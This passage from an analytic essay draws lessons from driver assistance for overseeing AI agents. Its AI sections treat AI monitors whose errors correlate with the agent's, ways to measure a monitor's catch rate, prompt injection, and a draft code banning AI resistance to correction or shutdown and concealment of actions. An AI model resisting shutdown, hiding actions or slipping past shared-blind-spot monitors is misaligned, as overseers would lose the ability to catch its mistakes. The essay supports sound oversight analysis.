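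The amateurs chose which positions the computers should examine more deeply, and which program to follow when the programs disagreed. This worked because the programs still had weaknesses that people could recognise. As the programs improved, their weaknesses became harder to spot, and a person who overruled the best program became much more likely to spoil a good move than to fix a bad one. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

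Chess suits machines better than driving does, though. The rules never change and the program can see the whole board, while a road crew can close a lane overnight. The history of chess suggests that a human's contribution can disappear as software improves, but we can't use it to predict when that will happen in driving.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern across many tasks. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

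| How the combination did | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| The same, in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
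| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

AI usually helped people, but adding people to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse. There was a gain in creative tasks that wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant.

Two of the tasks show the contrast clearly, because the same researchers tested them with the same setup and an equally accurate AI:

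| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits both results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about AEB, because in more than 95 percent of the combinations the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas AEB acts without the driver's approval. The findings apply better to a radiologist who sees the AI's assessment, or to a driver who can overrule driving software. The experiments also mostly measured average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including a person might still be worthwhile if they slightly lower the average but prevent rare,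 very serious errors.

The loss might have reflected older AI or badly designed experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have been the start of an improvement.

Newer evidence suggests it wasn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers hadn't tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies have now produced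 similar results.

The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps. The newer finding is exploratory, but it makes sense because if each party does what it is better at, nobody has to decide when one should overrule the other.

### When does a weaker human still add safety?

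A person can be worse than the software overall and still improve on it. What matters is whether the person's good corrections outnumber the harmful ones. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the person corrects, and w the share of the software's correct decisions that the person wrongly overrules. If every error is equally costly, the person helps when

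e × c > (1 − e) × w

This condition doesn't include the person's own accuracy. In the bird task, the AI alone was right on 73 of every 100 photographs and adding people raised that to 90, so good corrections outnumbered harmful ones by 17 per 100. In the hotel task, harmful corrections outnumbered good ones by 4 per 100.

The condition gets harder to meet as software improves. Suppose the person corrects half of the software's errors:

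| Software's error rate | The person must wrongly overrule fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 correct decisions |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

This is the same base-rate problem that AEB has, but with the human raising the false alarms. It is probably what happened in chess.

Driving is more forgiving, because the main cost of a needless takeover is that a worse driver is in control for a while. Using the IIHS rates, suppose the software has 1.28 crashes per million miles and the person has 4.06. If the person prevents a share c of the software's crashes and drives a share n of the miles needlessly, the combined rate is

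(1 − n) × (1 − c) × 1.28 + n × 4.06

Setting this equal to 1.28 gives the most needless driving the person can do before making the car less safe:

| Share of the software's crashes the person prevents | Break-even share of miles driven needlessly |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% |

Even a driver with three times the software's crash rate could make the car safer, provided they stayed alert and seldom took over without reason. This assumes that handing over control is itself safe, which may be optimistic.

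A human supervisor could probably prevent only a small share of the remaining crashes. In Waymo's own data, nearly half of those that caused injury were between one vehicle and another directly ahead of it. Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle in front, so most of these were probably other drivers hitting the Waymo from behind, which a supervisor could do little to prevent.

The benefit would also take a lot of labor. If a supervisor prevented 10 percent of the software's crashes, someone would have to watch about 7.8 million miles of driving for each crash prevented. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 390,000 hours, or nearly 200 years of full-time work. Few people could stay alert for a hazard that rare. A similar argument supports leaving AITIC's lowest-risk scans unread.

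Measuring the effect of a human supervisor would be better than calculating it. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened while a human was supervising the software. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't compare its crash rates with and without a supervisor.

### Who should be in front?

The evidence favours taking the human out of the driving seat on city streets where software has a record like Waymo's. Every year of delay means crashes that the software would have avoided. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the toll of human driving.

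This argument doesn't extend to the partial automation in cars that people can buy. Waymo's results come from its own sensors and software on streets it has chosen, and other systems can be very different. BlueCruise, for example, failed to slow for a stopped car. The argument doesn't yet extend to Waymo on freeways, either. It is therefore more sensible to ask which roads software should drive on than whether it is better in general. Letting software drive where it has a proven record and people drive elsewhere is also the kind of division of labour that did well in the 2026 meta-analysis.

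Some reasons to keep a human in front don't depend on the crash rate. One is that people who rarely drive will get worse at it. This matters for private car owners who still have to drive on some roads, but not for passengers in driverless taxis.

Another consideration is whether people consent to the risk. In the 2019 speech, Pratt described Guardian as a way to amplify human ability instead of replacing it, for example by letting an ageing parent keep driving for longer. Some people enjoy driving and would accept a higher risk to keep doing it. But pedestrians and other drivers share that risk without having agreed to it. Where driverless taxis exist, older people may also be able to stay independent without driving.

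Accountability is a stronger reason to keep the human in front. When a person illegally passes a school bus, the police know whom to fine. In Austin, the software passed one on the advice of an employee in another state, and companies won't say how often they rely on such advice. But regulators can also hold companies accountable. California took Waymo's whole fleet off the state's freeways six days after the Burlingame incident, and no regulator could do that to every person who might make the same mistake. Requiring companies to disclose their mileage and remote interventions would improve accountability more than putting a person behind the wheel to take the blame.

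Pratt also proposed having one automated system back up another, with no human in either role. In the 2019 speech, Pratt said Toyota would make Guardian standard on the e-Palette, its vehicle for transport services, as a "redundant check" on whichever company's software was driving. Writing for Toyota that December, Pratt argued that Guardian could check a self-driving system "from another point of view", making a failure less likely.

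This avoids the main weakness of a human supervisor, whose attention drifts when little happens for a long time. How much it adds depends on how differently the two systems fail. Toyota develops Guardian and its own Chauffeur from the same technology, so they would probably fail in some of the same situations. Guardian would be a better check on another company's software, especially if it had separate sensors. As with a human supervisor, its good corrections would also have to outweigh its harmful ones, which gets harder as the driving software improves.

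A guardian that watches only for collisions would probably not have helped in the incidents described above. The cars that entered the construction closure didn't hit anything, and neither did the one that passed the school bus. To intervene in these cases, a second system would have to interpret cones, police and stop arms independently, which would make it nearly a complete second driver. Engineers could at least test it safely by running it without access to the brakes or steering and counting how often its interventions would have been correct.

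## What does the contrast suggest for human oversight of AI systems?

People who use AI at work also have to decide whether the AI checks a person's work or a person checks the AI's. A programmer can write code, or an official can decide a benefit claim, and then have AI look for mistakes. Or an AI agent can do the work while a person approves its steps or interrupts it. An agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages.

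### One change to payment software, made both ways

Suppose an online shop's software retries a card payment when the bank doesn't reply. The bank may have taken the money before the connection dropped. If so, unless the second request carries the same reference number as the first, the bank will treat it as a new payment and charge the customer twice.

If a person goes first, a programmer spends most of a day writing the change and has to decide what counts as a failed payment, which is the dangerous part. An AI then reads the finished code and may comment that a payment that got no reply could still have gone through. The programmer adds the reference number if the comment is right, and loses a minute or two if it is wrong.

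If an agent goes first, it edits a dozen files and runs the shop's tests in 20 minutes. It asks for permission before each action, so the programmer clicks "approve" about 40 times, nearly always for something harmless. The tests pass because none simulates a bank that takes the money but doesn't reply. The programmer then reads several hundred lines of tidy code and has to notice that one line is missing.

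This programmer is in a similar position to a driver supervising BlueCruise, who has to notice that the car isn't slowing down. But the programmer has much more than eight seconds, and can read the code again tomorrow, ask a colleague, or try the change on a copy of the system that handles no real money.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Experiments on who should go first mostly compare showing people the AI's answer from the start with showing it only after they have given their own. That is a narrower comparison than the one between these two designs.

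*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessments and could change their answers. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence was at least 60 percent.

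| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for findings that need urgent care | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for less urgent findings | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 s | 139 s |

The AI had less influence on radiologists who committed to a judgment before seeing its flags. The clearest evidence comes from findings close to the 60 percent threshold, where a tiny difference in the AI's confidence determines whether a flag appears. A flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report the finding if they saw the flag from the start, but only 11 points more likely if they had already committed.

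Committing first didn't make the radiologists more accurate. The AI alone was right on 94 percent of findings, more often than either group. Radiologists who committed first changed their answer in only about 5 percent of their disagreements with the AI. Going by the published percentages, the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements that remained. These radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

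Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was wrong about one of these, radiologists who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 66 percent of the time, against 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, those who had committed first were right 94 percent of the time, against 96 percent. At face value, committing first gains four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right, so it improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time.

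The exact break-even point means little, because the study was small and so were the differences it found. Accuracy is also a crude measure here. Only 7 percent of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 93 percent. Still, people who are harder to mislead are probably also harder to correct.

Earlier experiments, mostly with non-experts, also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which committing first slightly improved predictions, one by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and one of Fogliato's own that found no difference.

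Some newer studies have every participant answer first, then show them the AI's advice and ask again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this method to study advice from several AIs at once. It measures how much the advice changes people's answers, but it can't show whether answering first helps, because no one sees the advice at the start.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that the benefit of answering first depends on how sure people are. In 206 trials where 27 participants had given a different answer from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident and 36 percent when they were most confident. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample. Even when they were most confident, participants switched far more often than the radiologists did, perhaps because the radiologists were experts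 doing a familiar task. If so, answering first would do little to protect a programmer who doesn't know how banks handle repeated requests.

Changing what people see on the screen has also had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking them reflective questions made little difference to that balance, and people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection combined with explanations reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes.

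### How people supervise coding agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, outside experiments. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
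| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and probably better than approving dozens of steps one by one. But interruptions would rise somewhat anyway, because users who approve each step can refuse one instead of interrupting the agent. People who dislike the product also tend to leave before they gain much experience.

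In the study, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupted to give context or a correction in about 3 of every 100 turns. We don't know how many turns needed either, so we can't tell what share of the agent's mistakes people catch.

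People are also less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic looked at actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on the most complex. One reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. The longest one in a thousand turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents have improved a lot since then, so people may well leave them alone for longer now.

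These supervisors get plenty of practice relying on the agent, as drivers do with partial automation. In a later report covering about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

Some of Anthropic's other figures are more reassuring. Only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, although that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. It resembles a Level 3 car, which has to detect its own limits and ask the driver to take over. It shares the car's weakness, because an agent that hasn't detected the risk of charging customers twice won't ask about it.

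### Is an AI monitor an independent backstop?

If a person can't check everything an agent does, another AI can check it first. In an August 2026 post, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed Claude Code's auto mode, which spares users from constantly approving actions. He argued that asking people to click "OK" every few steps wouldn't keep them safe, because they get tired of confirming. But he also noted that auto mode would have failed to stop the action in 11 percent of cases.

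A failure rate of 11 percent sounds good, but it could be much higher for the mistakes a particular agent makes. The person behind the monitor may also check less carefully, as Cymek and colleagues' inspectors seem to have done after a reliable robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of every 10,000 changes to the payment software:

| Who checks the agent | Mistakes the monitor misses | Remaining mistakes the person misses | Mistakes that reach customers |
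|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | No monitor | 50% | 50 |
| Independent monitor, then an attentive person | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Monitor with the agent's blind spots, then an attentive person | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Monitor with the agent's blind spots, then a relaxed person | 50% | 80% | 40 |

In the last row, adding the monitor barely helps. If the person stopped checking altogether, 50 mistakes would get through, as many as with no monitor.

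Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This matters for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, because when both are wrong, the monitor detects a disagreement if their answers differ but approves the mistake if they match.

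| Set of answers | Agreement when both models were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, about 14,000 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, about 12,000 questions | 42% | 13% |

Choosing a monitor from a different company would help only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

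More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It warns that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they become harder for people to find, which is when people are most likely to leave the checking to AI.

The 60 percent figure leaves out every question that only one model got wrong, so it doesn't mean that a monitor would miss 60 percent of an agent's mistakes. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key contains errors, two good models can agree on a right answer that is marked wrong, which would exaggerate the trend among accurate models. Models have improved a lot since these studies, and checking an agent's actions is a different task from answering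 exam questions.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges. They took the most accurate model from each company and graded the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were mistaken. A monitor that is weaker than the agent could therefore send the person many false alarms.

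So an AI monitor is probably not an independent backstop, though it can still be useful. Giving the monitor different information can make it more independent. For example, the shop could add a simple conventional program that counts the charges for each order and holds any second charge until a person has looked at it. This program never reads the agent's code, so it can't misinterpret the code as another language model might. The program would be less independent if the same agent had written it.

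### Which lessons carry over from cars?

Cooperative steering keeps the driver involved in part of the task, and the same approach would probably work with AI agents. In the payment example, the programmer could write the rule for when a retry is allowed, and a test for the case where the bank doesn't reply, before seeing any of the agent's code. The agent would write the rest. The programmer would still have to think about the dangerous part, and the computer could run the test after every later change, so that check wouldn't depend on a person's attention. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' tentative finding that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task.

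An AI that checks a person's work should also intervene briefly and visibly. An AI that reviews code, for example, could comment on a suspect line and let the programmer accept or dismiss the comment. If it silently rewrote the code instead, and did so again whenever the programmer changed it back, it would have some of the flaws that made MCAS dangerous. Its comments should also be rare, or programmers will learn to ignore them, as many radiologists did with CAD's marks.

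The backstop's catch rate is easier to measure in an office than on the road. The shop could plant known faults in changes to a test copy of its software and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer found 40 of 50, the catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent. The planted faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who is good at finding other faults might still miss those. The planted faults should also be rare, since people who expect a fault in every fifth change will look harder than usual. The shop could test an AI monitor in the same way.

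Other parts of the comparison depend on features of driving. An AI that checks code doesn't have to act within a second or two, as an emergency brake does, and its false alarms waste minutes instead of causing crashes. It should therefore be easier for a machine to back up a programmer than a driver. But human supervision should also work better for an AI agent than for a car on a motorway, because the agent can usually pause safely while someone thinks.

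Supervising agents is harder than supervising a car in two ways. A driver supervises one car, while an office worker may have several agents running at once. Agents can also face people who are trying to make them fail. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, than about accidental damage. A catch rate measured on accidental mistakes may therefore be too high for mistakes that someone causes on purpose.

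### Is putting the human first too slow?

The strongest objection to having people do the work with AI as backup is that it gives up most of the speed that makes agents useful. If the payment change takes a programmer six hours, but an agent's work and a careful review take one hour in total, having the programmer do it adds five hours. More human involvement doesn't always improve the result, either. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models may explain both changes, but the figures give little reason to think that constant human involvement was essential.

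For most work, the objection seems right. Suppose one serious fault gets through in every 100 changes when the programmer goes first, and three when the agent does. Over 100 changes, letting the agent go first saves 500 hours and lets through two more faults. Putting the programmer first is worthwhile only if each extra fault does more harm than losing 250 hours of work. A misplaced button does far less harm than that, but charging thousands of customers twice could easily do more. The company could therefore let agents go first on most changes and keep people first on the few that could do serious harm.

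Dividing the work this way could also keep most of the agent's speed advantage on risky changes. If the programmer spends an hour writing the retry rule and the test, and the agent does the rest, the job takes about two hours instead of six. This argument for human involvement will weaken if agents come to make far fewer mistakes than programmers, just as it weakens for driverless cars that make far fewer mistakes than human drivers.

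Another reply is that human control is worth some loss of speed even when it doesn't reduce everyday mistakes. Microsoft takes roughly this position in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for the models it develops itself. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes its main requirements:

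- Models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people.
- They must stay within the limits that operators set and must not expand their own goals.
- They must make their reasoning visible and must not conceal their actions.
- If they delegate work to other AI systems, those systems must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions.

These principles are mostly about who makes the final decision, not who does the work. An agent could follow all of them and still write the whole payment change while a bored programmer clicks "approve". The power to shut it down would help only if the programmer noticed the problem in time. The draft doesn't answer the objection about speed, because it doesn't require people to do the work themselves. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to revise it before using it to guide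 model development from 2027.

The requirement to stay within set limits could still make a supervisor's job much easier. If the agent can edit the payment code but can't release it or move money, the programmer can review the finished change once instead of watching every step. The company could make this safer by enforcing those limits through the agent's access rights, so that they hold even if the model doesn't follow its code of conduct. Many companies already seem to use safeguards. In Anthropic's data, 80 percent of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.
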